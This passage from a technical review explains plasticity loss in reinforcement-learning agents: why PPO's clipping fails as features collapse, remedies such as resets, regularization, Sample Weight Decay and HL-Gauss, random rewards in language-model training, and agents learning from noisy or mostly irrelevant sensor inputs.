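The clipping fails because it applies to each state separately, while all states share the same weights. For example, if an action's score is a weighted sum of the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) and state A has features (1, 0), an update of size 1 along A's features adds 1 to the first weight. The action's score doesn't change in a state with features (0, 1), but it rises by 0.99 in a state with features (0.99, 0.14), almost as much as in A. When the rank of the features is high, many pairs of states have features that overlap little, so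 an update for one state has little effect on the other. As units die, more pairs have similar features, and updates affect both states. If only one unit is still alive, all feature vectors lie on a single line and every update changes the action scores in every state.

A version of the toy model that Moalla and colleagues analyse shows how this breaks the limit. Suppose one unit is alive, with an output of 1 in state X and 0.5 in state Y. There are two actions, equally likely at first, and the first is better than expected in both states. Training widens the gap d between the two actions' weights. The probability of the better action is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) in X and 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈᐟ²) in Y. The limit allows a 20% rise, from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability in X reaches 0.6 when d is about 0.41, and examples from X then stop widening the gap. Examples from Y keep widening it until the probability in Y also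 reaches 0.6, when d is about 0.81. By then the probability in X is 0.69, a rise of 38%. If the unit's output had opposite signs in the two states, each state's updates would lower the probability of the better action in the other.

The measurements fit this account. In Phoenix, violations of the limit had no clear relation to rank while rank was high, but became extreme as rank approached single digits. The collapsed networks were also much worse at learning to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, which explains why the agents did not recover. The researchers claim a causal connection mainly for the period around collapse, and they tested only fairly small networks without normalization layers. It remains unclear why rank declines.

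Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), aims to limit change in the policy's hidden layers as well as in its output. It penalizes the squared change, since the last batch of data, in the sums that enter the units' activation functions. The penalty acts on these sums because a dead unit passes no gradient back from its output. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and brought the updates closer to the clipping limit. The team ran 15 agents per game with different numbers of passes over the data, and with PFO none collapsed.

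Another intervention made the policy and the critic share their hidden layers. With sharing, performance held up better in Phoenix, where rewards are frequent, but collapsed in Gravitar, where they are rare. When the team hid each reward in Phoenix with a probability of 90%, sharing became harmful there too. The screens remained accurate, so the loss of rewards alone caused this change.

### Which remedies work for PPO

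Researchers developed most remedies for agents that learn from a replay buffer, or for supervised networks. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well they transfer to PPO. Their main task was a small maze in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training ran for ten rounds, with 100 mazes to start with and one of three changes between rounds:

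- a new shuffling of the input pixels, the same for every maze in the round
- 100 new mazes in place of the old ones
- 100 new mazes in addition to the old ones

Unlike observation noise, a fixed shuffle hides no information, so an ideal learner would do equally well in every round, but PPO got steadily worse. It also got worse when new mazes replaced the old ones, even though both sets came from the same distribution.

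| Remedy | What it does | Result with PPO in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| CReLU | gives each unit two outputs | worked for new mazes, failed for shuffled pixels |
| Plasticity injection | adds a fresh copy of the final layer and freezes the old one | did worse than no remedy under all three changes |
| Final-layer reset | periodically draws new weights for the final layer | failed under all three changes |
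| ReDo | resets dormant units | helped somewhat, but did worse than no remedy when mazes accumulated |
| L2 regularization | pulls weights towards zero | helped under all three changes |
| Regenerative regularization | pulls weights towards their initial values | helped under all three changes |
| Soft shrink and perturb | shrinks all weights slightly after each update and adds a little randomness | helped under all three changes |
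| Layer normalization | rescales each layer's activations | restored training performance, with mixed results on unseen mazes |

Soft shrink and perturb combined with layer normalization did best overall. After each update, soft shrink and perturb multiplies every weight by 0.999999 and adds a millionth of a freshly drawn initial weight. If the gradients were zero, a weight would lose about a tenth of its size in 100,000 updates. The ranking of methods was much the same in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, soft shrink and perturb and regenerative regularization each raised the score over 20 runs.

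Juliani and Ash also found that larger weights and more dead units correlated with lost performance. In a statistical model with all five of their internal measurements, weight size still predicted training performance, but the dead-unit count did not. The dead-unit count was the only significant predictor of performance in mazes the agent had not trained on. Juliani and Ash suspect that the underlying problem is weights drifting away from their initial distribution and that dead units result from this drift, though they say that correlations cannot establish this. Unlike Abbas and colleagues, they found no significant link between lost performance and shrinking gradients or smaller weight changes.

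The studies also disagree about normalization. It restored PPO's training performance in the maze and preserved plasticity best in Lyle and colleagues' tests, but Dohare and colleagues list it among the popular methods that increased the loss of plasticity in their tests. A remedy that works for one algorithm and one kind of change may therefore fail for another, and its success without noise is weak evidence that it will help with noise.

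### Giving recent experience more weight

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, look for the cause in the replay buffer. Suppose the buffer holds k episodes and the network has already reached the lowest possible loss on the first k − 1. The gradient on those old episodes is then zero, so only the newest episode can change the weights. That episode makes up 1/k of the data, so it contributes only 1/k of its full gradient, which is a tenth for the tenth episode and a ten-thousandth for the ten-thousandth.

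The derivation also contains a second term for changes in the bootstrapped targets. Wu and colleagues remove it by looking at the last step of an episode, where no future reward remains to estimate. The term remains at all earlier steps, and Sokar and colleagues found that moving targets were the main source of dormancy. Real replay buffers also discard their oldest data once they are full, so the newest episode's share then stops falling. The 1/k rule therefore describes one influence on the gradient, under idealised conditions.

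Their method, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent experience from the buffer more often. Each stored step gets the weight

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

and the chance of drawing it is proportional to w. If T is 1 million steps and w_min is 0.1, a step that is 200,000 steps old has a weight of 0.8, and one that is 950,000 steps old has the minimum of 0.1. Training uses the newer one eight times as often.

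The team tested Sample Weight Decay with three algorithms on simulated robots and three Atari games, with five runs per task on the standard robots and in Atari. They report improvements of 13.7% to 30.1% in the interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. On a running humanoid, the gain was largest at five updates per environment step, the highest replay ratio they tried. The reverse rule, which favours old experience, produced smaller gradients and lower scores than uniform sampling, which supports the claim that the age of the data matters. The best results came from combining Sample Weight Decay with shrink and perturb.

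### Language models and random rewards

Large language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, often with PPO or a related algorithm, but there appears to be no solid measurement yet of one gradually losing its plasticity during that stage. The closest results concern other stages of training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found that models given too much supervised fine-tuning on example answers often gained little from later reinforcement learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in models trained on ordinary text, and tentatively concludes that increasing model size delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

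There is more evidence on random rewards. A language model that learns mathematics by reinforcement typically writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Some researchers have instead rewarded answers at random. The model still reads the question accurately, so only the feedback is random.

Random feedback does not always do harm, and its effect can depend on the state of the network that receives it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One came from the end of its general training on text and the other from slightly later, when training on more selective data had begun. Each version trained for 500 updates on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one's accuracy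 on synthetic maths problems rose from 2.5% by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and the later one's rose from 13.5% by an average of 13.7 points.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to chance reinforcement of useful behaviour the model already had. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the Qwen2.5-Math models retrieve memorised answers, and adds that such rewards typically make a model worse at predicting text in general. Memorised answers can't fully explain gains on newly generated problems such as those Mao and colleagues used.

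In a small, controlled test environment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's output more random and caused a catastrophic loss of ability. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested consistently wrong feedback by rewarding a model for matching incorrect answers it had originally produced. The model's average training reward was 149% higher than when it was trained on correct answers, because it was already likely to give the incorrect ones. But it soon became overconfident, stopped exploring alternatives and lost accuracy.

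One experiment by Mao and colleagues combined random feedback with random input. They replaced the whole prompt with random tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, and trained a version of OLMo-2 that started at 20.5% accuracy. Over 32 runs of 500 updates, its accuracy on real maths problems stayed between 14.5% and 23%. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and randomised only the question, the best run reached 68.5%. Training on fully random prompts therefore barely improved the model, but it did not make it collapse either. Runs of 500 updates are too short to rule out the slow damage that ruined the walking ant.

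## Simulated robots trained with noisy sensors

Noisy sensors can harm a robot in two ways, by hiding its true state while it acts and by putting errors into the data it learns from. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared these effects on cart-pole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. Agents trained on exact readings coped well with observation noise added at test time, but when the noise was present during training, the average return fell to nearly zero.

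Agents trained on exact readings did well despite the noise, so missing information can't explain this fall. A good policy existed, but training with noise failed to find it. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of both the cart-pole and the noise at once, but they did not examine the networks' internal workings. They trained only two algorithms with noise: PPO, and RAP, which trains an agent against a population of adversaries. Random errors in the motor commands during training did little harm unless they were very large.

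Randomly varying the robot's physical properties during training can also help. PPO agents trained on cart-poles of widely varying lengths and masses had an average error of 0.35 (spread 0.04) when both observations and actions were noisy at test time. Agents trained without that variation had an average error of 2.53, but the spread was 5.96, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference.

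### SAC on three tasks

Bordne and Biedenkapp asked whether lost plasticity explains why agents learn so badly from noisy data. They trained SAC on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The tasks were humanoid-walk, quadruped-run and walker-run, in which a two-legged robot runs. The agents received body readings such as joint positions, not images. The researchers added Gaussian noise to either the observations (standard deviation up to 0.05) or the actions (up to 0.3).

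Each agent trained for one million steps at a replay ratio of 1, 4 or 8. There were four versions of SAC:

- the standard algorithm
- SAC with layer normalization before every ReLU
- SAC with periodic resets, which give the actor and critics new random weights and clear the optimizer's running averages every 200,000 steps
- SAC with both

With five random seeds for each combination, this makes 60 runs per task and noise setting.

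Layer normalization subtracts the layer's mean from each unit's weighted sum and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four ReLU units have sums of −8, −6, −4 and −2, so that all of them output zero. Their mean is −5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so normalization turns the sums into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the last two units become active. Common implementations then apply a learned scale and shift, so a unit can still end up outputting zero for every input.

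### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed periodic resets in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. To provoke it, they let a SAC agent collect 100 data points on quadruped-run, updated it 100,000 times on those points alone and then resumed normal training. The agent hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

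In another test, a SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which learned quickly. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

Training uses early data more than late data, even when it samples the replay buffer at random. If the buffer discards nothing, the expected number of times that training has used a transition from step t by step T is proportional to ln(T/t). After a million steps, training has used a transition from step 10,000 between six and seven times as often, on average, as one from step 500,000. A reset at step 800,000 removes this imbalance among the transitions already stored, because the new weights have not trained on any of them. The reset has to leave the buffer intact, since emptying it as well did serious harm in the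 tests.

Across the DeepMind Control tasks, SAC's interquartile mean score rose from 501 to 656 with resets, though the 95% confidence intervals (389 to 609 and 549 to 753) overlap. Resets made no real difference on cheetah-run, which standard SAC already solved.

Noise could do lasting harm through the primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its early data. Bordne and Biedenkapp reason that errors with a mean of zero should cancel out over many samples if the agent weights all samples equally. An agent with a primacy bias would instead retain the particular errors in its early samples. If so, resets and other plasticity interventions should help more as the noise grows. The argument applies less directly to observations than to rewards, because averaging over many samples does not reveal the true state behind any single noisy reading.

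### The plasticity probe

To measure plasticity during training, Bordne and Biedenkapp set the critic a small extra learning problem and recorded how much of the error it could remove:

plasticity = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

L_before is the critic's loss on the probe, and L_after is its loss after a fixed number of training steps. A value of 1 means training removed all of the error, and 0 means it removed none. The value can be negative if the updates for some inputs increase the error on others, and negative values count as 0.

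The targets are the critic's own current outputs plus a random change for each input:

y = f(x) + sin(ε)

ε is an angle drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2π. If the critic outputs 40 for one input and 43 for another, the targets might be 40.7 and 42.1. The squared sine of ε averages one half, so the initial loss is about 0.5 for every network. If training reduces it to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

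Lyle and colleagues built their targets around a single number, the network's average output. Their initial loss therefore depends on how widely the outputs vary, and a critic whose outputs range over thousands starts with a huge loss. The new version makes the starting losses comparable, but the changes to be learned are never larger than 1. Such small changes may be hard for a critic with outputs in the thousands to learn, so value divergence probably lowers measured plasticity by itself. The probe also tests only how well the critic can fit arbitrary changes, and an agent may need other abilities to find a better policy.

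### What the noise did

Mild observation noise strongly impaired standard SAC on quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, while action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels. The two noise scales aren't directly comparable, because the body's physics absorbs part of an action error before it reaches the next state. Bordne and Biedenkapp regard these results as confirming what Glossop and colleagues found. The results do confirm that training with noise hurts performance, but they don't include agents trained on exact readings and given noisy ones only at test time.

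The relation between noise, plasticity and performance differed by task:

| Task | Critic's plasticity as observation noise rises | Plasticity and final score | Benefit from resets or layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| quadruped-run | falls | more plastic runs tend to score higher, and most runs that fail have lost nearly all plasticity | largest of the three |
| humanoid-walk | falls, but less clearly | same tendency but weaker, and many runs fail with only mild loss | some, but none at noise of 0.05 |
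| walker-run | rises | more plastic runs score slightly lower | none |

Resets alone had the best combined score over the three tasks at every level of observation noise. Adding layer normalization to the resets made the results worse at all three levels. Standard SAC and SAC with layer normalization alone fell further behind as the noise increased, as predicted. Under action noise, agents with resets also beat standard SAC, but their advantage didn't grow with the noise, and resets alone were no longer better than resets with layer normalization.

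How much the advantage grew depends partly on how the researchers scaled the scores. They set a random agent to 0 and the best version at each noise level to 1. Suppose a random agent scores 20 and two versions score 800 and 710 without noise, but 200 and 110 with it. The gap is 90 points in both cases, but the weaker version's scaled score falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Bordne and Biedenkapp defend the scaling by arguing that the same gap matters more when the best attainable score is low. That is reasonable, but the scaled advantage can then grow even when the gap in raw points stays constant or shrinks.

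Plasticity fell mostly very early in training, and observation noise made this early drop worse. In agents with resets, plasticity dropped again after each reset, but by less each time. With resets alone, the later drops became negligible. When the agents also had layer normalization, a drop persisted after every reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp call the combination's poor result surprising and do not explain it.

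### How value estimates diverge

Standard SAC had a worse failure than gradual loss of plasticity on quadruped-run with observation noise of 0.05. Its critics' estimates became far too high, and training did not recover. Such overestimation has both an ordinary statistical source and a more dangerous one.

Suppose that two actions are equally good and that the critic's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent prefers whichever action looks better, and the larger of the two errors averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. A target based on the maximum is therefore too high by 0.56 on average. If fresh errors of this size arise at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate B settles where

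B = 0.99 · (B + 0.564)

which gives a B of about 56. This is a serious error in these tasks, where the reward is at most 1 per step and no true value can exceed 100.

SAC counters the problem by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates for each action. If the critics' errors are independent, the average error of the preferred action in the example changes from +0.56 to −0.10. Over many steps, this error accumulates to about −10, a moderate underestimate instead of a large overestimate.

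In this example, the overestimate stops at 56 because the errors have a fixed size. Estimates can grow without limit if training on one state also raises the estimate for the next, which raises the target. Suppose an increase of 1 in the current state's estimate raises the next state's by 1.02. The target then rises by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, training raises the current estimate to match, and the excess grows by about 1% per round. After 1,000 rounds, it is about 17,000 times its original size. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates doesn't help if both are rising.

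In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming experiment on finger-spin, a simpler task in which a simulated finger spins an object. SAC collected 1,000 random samples and trained on them 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 times before normal training resumed. The critic's estimates started at a sensible level and then diverged, and more priming delayed later learning further. Many agents eventually recovered once enough new data had corrected the inflated values, though some remained stuck with a low effective rank.

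This result challenges the idea that the agents fail by overfitting. A critic that overfits its early data should at least be accurate on those data, but this critic gave inflated estimates for states and actions it had trained on. Hussing and colleagues also saw divergence in normal training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step. Over five runs, the divergence began at arbitrary times, not only at the start.

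The researchers think the problem starts with actions that are missing from the data. The bootstrapped target uses the critic's estimate for whatever action the actor would choose next. If no stored transition contains a similar action, nothing corrects an overestimate. Forcing the actor to stay close to the recorded actions during priming greatly reduced divergence but did not eliminate it. The researchers suspect that Adam's running averages then amplify the errors, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

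One remedy is to divide the outputs of the critic's last hidden layer by the length of their vector, so that the vector always has length 1. Outputs of (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8). The hidden layers can then no longer inflate the critic's value estimates, because only the final layer's weights set the scale. With this change, the estimates stayed reasonable through 100,000 priming updates. On simulated dogs, which are hard to control, SAC with this normalization learned well at one update per step. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, because a reset cannot help an agent that diverges before it has earned any reward.

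At high replay ratios, resetting the actor, or both the actor and the critic, still improved results after normalization had controlled the value estimates, so value divergence wasn't the only problem. On hopper-hop, a one-legged hopping task, normalization worked better with one critic than with the lower estimate from two, probably because the lower estimate was pessimistic and discouraged exploration. In some other tasks, using a single critic made learning unstable.

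### Did lost plasticity cause the failures?

The researchers set the noise level themselves, so the differences between noise levels are experimental evidence that noise lowered the critic's plasticity on quadruped-run. The evidence that plasticity affected the final score is weaker. It is a correlation across all 60 runs at a given noise level, which include four versions of SAC and three replay ratios. Resets could produce this correlation by raising both plasticity and scores, even if neither affected the other.

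Failure to learn may also cause plasticity loss. A robot that keeps falling over collects repetitive data, which may reduce its critic's plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that learning failure and plasticity loss reinforce each other on the harder tasks, but say they have not verified the mechanism directly.

Noise may make the value estimates diverge, which could explain both the low plasticity and the low scores on quadruped-run. According to Klein and colleagues, networks that learn targets with a large average tend to store that average in their weights, even though a bias term would be enough. Large targets also produce large errors and therefore large gradients. These make the weights grow, which can reduce plasticity.

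Layer normalization mainly prevented value divergence and still allowed some loss of plasticity, while resets prevented both. Agents with layer normalization alone did worse than agents with resets and fell further behind as the noise grew, which could mean that losing plasticity harms agents separately from divergence. But resets also discard whatever the network learned from early noisy data and prompt new exploration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plasticity.

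If agents fail because they overfit noisy early samples, then noise should do more harm at higher replay ratios, where agents make more updates per step. In general it did not, which is evidence against overfitting as the main explanation, at least for ratios between 1 and 8.

None of the proposed mechanisms explains the results on humanoid-walk well. The estimates did not diverge as they did on quadruped-run, many agents failed with only mild plasticity loss, and all four versions of SAC ended at a similar level under the strongest observation noise. Some agents failed even without noise. Missing information may explain part of the drop, because the noise had the same width on every sensor channel, and an error that is trivial for a fast-changing reading could obscure one that varies little. Giving the critic the true state during training, and the actor only the noisy one, would show how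 much of the damage comes through the critic.

The main results also do not establish that noise makes neurons dormant, which is the first step in the claimed causal chain. The study did not report how many neurons were dormant, and a critic can lose plasticity while its neurons are still active.

### Training the critic by classification

If noise harms agents by corrupting the critic's targets, a loss that is less sensitive to bad targets might help. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced the usual squared error with a classification loss called HL-Gauss. The critic divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each. Its estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bins' values.

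Training spreads each target over several neighbouring bins in a bell curve. With bins one unit wide and the paper's standard smoothing, a target of 50.3 puts about 46% of the probability on the bin at 50, 34% on 51 and 13% on 49. The gradient for each logit is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 in size. With squared error, a target off by 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as one off by 1.

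Farebrother and colleagues tested the two losses on recorded Atari play after adding random amounts to the rewards. Performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss as the noise increased. The added amounts ranged from zero to a maximum of 0.1, 0.3 or 1, so they made the targets larger as well as noisier. At the highest setting, they added 0.5 per step on average, which raises values by up to 50 with a discount factor of 0.99.

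In a second test, the researchers varied the randomness of the games themselves. Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time and ignores the new one. HL-Gauss outperformed squared error with sticky actions, but the two did about equally well without them. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the main text and the conclusions agree on this one.)

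HL-Gauss also preserved more plasticity when a network had to predict numbers whose average rose in stages from 0 to 32. In offline training, most of its advantage disappeared when the targets used the recorded next action instead of the one with the highest estimate. Those targets follow a fixed policy and shift less, so part of the benefit seems to come from handling moving targets. The same output format trained with squared error brought no gain, so keeping the estimates within a fixed range wasn't enough by itself.

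None of these tests added noise to the observations. The results make HL-Gauss a promising remedy for the value divergence on quadruped-run, but nobody appears to have tried it there.

### Random changes that keep units active

On walker-run, observation noise was associated with higher plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that mild noise acted as a regularizer by making the task slightly harder and keeping the agent from settling early on simple behaviour. They did not test this, but research on agents that learn from images offers a clearer example of random input changes protecting a network.

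Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, studied DrQ-v2, an algorithm that controls simulated robots from camera images and augments its training data by shifting each image a few pixels in a random direction. They trained agents with and without augmentation, and with and without resets, in five runs each. Resets improved performance markedly in agents trained without augmentation, but helped only slightly and sometimes did harm in agents trained with it. Augmentation alone also beat resets alone, which suggests it already preserved most of the plasticity that resets would restore.

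This study did count active units. With augmentation, the share of active units in the critic stayed almost as high as in a new network, but it was much lower without augmentation. The actor and the encoder, which processes the image, showed similar trends with and without augmentation. Random variation in the input thus went with more active units, whereas the first link in the claimed chain predicts fewer.

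Ma and colleagues tested whether the critic's lost plasticity was limiting the agent's performance by using plasticity injection, which adds fresh weights. In agents trained on Walker Run for a million steps without augmentation, injection into the critic improved performance significantly. In agents that had used augmentation from the start, injection into either the actor or the critic changed nothing. This experiment gives better causal evidence than a correlation because injection preserves the agent's existing knowledge and behaviour. However, the agents were trained without sensor noise, and the experiment does not show that silent units in particular were the cause.

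Augmentation differs from sensor noise in two ways that may explain their different effects. Shifting an image loses almost no information because the robot's posture stays visible, while noise in a joint reading hides the true angle. Augmentation also applies a new shift each time the agent trains on a stored image, so the critic cannot memorise any one version. The error in a stored sensor reading stays the same each time it is reused.

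Timing mattered, as it did for Bordne and Biedenkapp. Ma and colleagues could turn augmentation off without much harm once it had restored the critic's plasticity early in training, but the critic did not recover if they turned it on too late. They therefore proposed starting with a low replay ratio and raising it only after the critic's share of active units recovers. In their tests, agents trained this way learned more from the same amount of experience than agents trained with any fixed ratio.

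## Agents whose observations are mostly irrelevant noise

Noise in a robot's joint readings can lower the agent's score simply by hiding the robot's posture. Researchers can rule out this explanation by leaving the real readings untouched and adding irrelevant ones. If the agent then does worse, it has failed to find the useful inputs or to learn from them.

In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) built a test called the extremely noisy environment. They gave four simulated robots extra input channels that deliver new random numbers at every step, usually drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the hardest version, 99% of the inputs are noise, and the agent isn't told which ones are real.

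### How 17 readings disappear among 1,700

HalfCheetah has 17 real readings. If these make up 1% of the inputs, the other 1,683 inputs are noise. If all the inputs are independent and have equal variance, and a first-layer unit gives them weights of equal size, noise supplies 99% of the variance in the unit's weighted sum. The signal's amplitude is then √(17/1,683), or about a tenth, of the noise's.

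Training can reverse this ratio, but it has to change a lot of weights. A first layer of 256 units has 430,848 weights on noise inputs, and these must shrink to about a hundredth of the size of the weights on real inputs to bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

Irrelevant inputs also make it easier for an agent to memorise data, because each stored observation keeps its own random numbers. With 1,683 noise inputs, a single linear unit can match any targets for up to 1,683 stored observations using the noise alone. This fit is useless for the next observation, which comes with new random numbers.

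### Automatic Noise Filtering

The proposed remedy, Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF), uses dynamic sparse training. A sparse network lacks most of the possible connections between its units, and dynamic sparse training keeps changing which connections exist. ANF applies this only to the connections between the inputs and the first hidden layer:

1. Before training, delete a random 80% of these connections in the actor and both critics. Each input keeps about 51 of its 256 connections.
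2. Train as usual for 1,000 environment steps.
3. Delete the 5% of remaining connections with the weights closest to zero.
4. Add the same number of connections in random places, each with a weight of zero, and return to step 2.

The method also clears Adam's running averages for deleted connections, so a connection that later returns starts with fresh ones. On HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the actor has 8,704 input connections, and each round replaces about 435 of them. Most new connections lead to noise inputs, because step 4 adds connections without considering which inputs are useful. Step 3 does the selection, and it works only if weights on noise inputs stay small.

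Grooten and colleagues explain why they should with a linear unit that has one real input x₁ and one noise input x₂. The unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is a·x₁. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the noise weight is

[(w₁ − a)·x₁ + w₂x₂] · x₂

Once w₁ is close to a, the gradient for w₂ is roughly w₂x₂², which has the same sign as w₂, so each update moves w₂ towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and x₂ = 2, one update shrinks it by 4%. Earlier in training, the term (w₁ − a)·x₁x₂ can push w₂ in either direction, but these pushes mostly cancel if the noise averages zero. The researchers call the general claim a conjecture because they derive it only for this simple case, and a critic's bootstrapped targets are always noisier than the targets here. All their agents, with or without ANF, also used a slight weight decay, which helps to shrink unused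 weights.

On HalfCheetah with 90% noise, the average number of connections rose for real inputs and fell for noise inputs, as predicted. Some of the 17 real inputs also lost connections, presumably because the agent could do without them.

### Results with up to 99% noise

The baselines were standard SAC and TD3, a related algorithm for continuous actions, both with dense networks, meaning networks that have all their connections. Each agent trained for a million steps, with five runs per setting. These are the average returns with 90% noise:

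| Task | Real inputs | Noise inputs | Standard TD3 | TD3 with ANF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 376 | 3,384 | 817 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 153 | 9,453 | 11,086 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 153 | 3,555 | 4,622 |
| Hopper | 11 | 99 | 2,942 | 3,330 |

At this level, the dense network failed only on Humanoid, where standard agents return about 4,500 without noise. On the other three robots, large gaps appeared at 95% noise and above. On HalfCheetah with 98% noise, SAC averaged 6,124 and ANF averaged 9,250, according to the appendix by Grooten and colleagues. Their statement that standard agents could not learn a decent policy on these three robots with 98% noise therefore overstates the failure on HalfCheetah. ANF still returned about 10,000 there with 99% noise.

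Humanoid has nine noise inputs per real one, the same as the other robots, so the ratio alone can't explain its collapse. The absolute number of noise inputs may matter because having more of them makes memorising easier. With 99% noise, Humanoid has 37,224 noise inputs, more than the 25,000 random steps that the agents collect before training starts. A single linear unit could therefore fit any targets for all of those steps using only the noise. ANF also struggled on Humanoid at the highest noise levels.

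On Humanoid with 90% noise, a network with a fixed, random 20% of its input connections beat the dense one, though ANF did much better than both. Random deletion leaves the proportion of noise entering each unit about the same, so the fixed network probably benefited from having fewer weights to fit to noise.

The team also removed connections from the hidden layer. On Humanoid, an actor with a twentieth of the dense network's weights still returned 4,806. On HalfCheetah, the same reduction gave a return of 8,358, lower than the dense network's.

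### Louder, shifted and shuffled noise

ANF still performed well when the noise had a larger amplitude. On HalfCheetah with 90% noise, ANF-SAC's return at a noise standard deviation of 16 was almost as high as standard SAC's at 1. The researchers also tested noise that imitated real readings, drawing it from the distribution of each real reading recorded for a trained agent. This noise considerably reduced returns for both TD3 and ANF-TD3, but ANF-TD3's returns remained much higher.

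Noise that no longer averaged zero did more harm. ANF still beat standard SAC at every mean tested, but its own return fell steeply at a mean of 4. These are the average returns on HalfCheetah with 98% noise and a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean of the noise | SAC | SAC with ANF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,124 | 9,250 |
| 1 | 3,744 | 5,642 |
| −2 | 419 | 5,048 |
| 4 | −35 | 637 |

With a shifted mean, the early updates to the noise weights need not cancel, so those weights can grow and survive the pruning. A shifted mean might also keep some units inactive on almost every observation. If a unit's initial weights are drawn from a distribution with mean zero and the noise has a mean of 4, the constant part of the unit's weighted sum is typically four times as large as the part that varies. Ignoring the bias and the few real inputs, about 23% of such ReLU units would be active on fewer than one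 observation in 700. This is only an estimate for a new dense network, and Grooten and colleagues did not count inactive units. Subtracting each input's average would remove the constant part.

In another test, where 95% of the inputs were noise, the researchers shuffled the order of all inputs every million steps. Scores dropped after each shuffle, but agents with ANF recovered faster than dense ones on all four robots. The agents got no warning and had a replay buffer of a million steps, so they presumably kept training on observations in the old order for a long time. Slow recovery is therefore not clear evidence that the network was damaged.

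*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, a 2024 follow-up, applied the approach to agents that learn their reward function from human preferences. In these agents, irrelevant inputs can distort the learned reward as well as the policy. With dynamic sparse training in both the reward model and the agent, learning succeeded with up to 95% noise, but only in tasks where the same inputs stayed relevant throughout.

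### Whether silent units play a part

Nobody appears to have counted dormant neurons in agents trained in the extremely noisy environment. Grooten's co-authors Sokar and Dohare led the studies of dormant units in Atari agents and the walking ant described earlier, but their paper with Grooten doesn't include this measurement. Grooten et al. claim that ANF maintains plasticity because connections to the real inputs recovered after each shuffle. This recovery shows that the connections can adapt, but it doesn't show that the whole network learns as well as a newly initialized one.

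The results show that irrelevant input can stop an agent from learning, but they give no evidence that dead units are the reason. ANF removes individual connections and adds new ones elsewhere, which is different from deleting dormant neurons, a change that left the Atari agents' scores unchanged.

Replacing connections may help for reasons other than filtering out noise. ANF-SAC matched or outperformed SAC on Humanoid and HalfCheetah even without noise. According to *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers first used sparse networks to save computation and later to counter plasticity loss.

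Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested dynamic sparse training on a simulated dog and humanoid without added noise. They removed 60% of the connections and varied the size of each part of the agent separately. Large dense critics deteriorated badly, and dynamic sparse training helped them most reliably. Actors did better with a fixed sparse network, and a well-designed encoder needed no sparsity. ANF's advantage under noise may therefore come partly from reducing deterioration in the critic, as well as from disconnecting noise inputs. Changing only the hidden-layer connections of an agent with noisy inputs would help separate the two effects, because those changes cannot disconnect a noise input.

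### Distractors that behave like real readings

The noise in these tests has no pattern over time, even when its values imitate real readings. Irrelevant signals in the world often do have one. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, added three kinds of distractor to simulated robots: signals that fluctuate or oscillate by themselves, signals that match the scale and rhythm of real readings, and signals that drift as the episode goes on. SAC trained for 300,000 steps, with five runs per setting:

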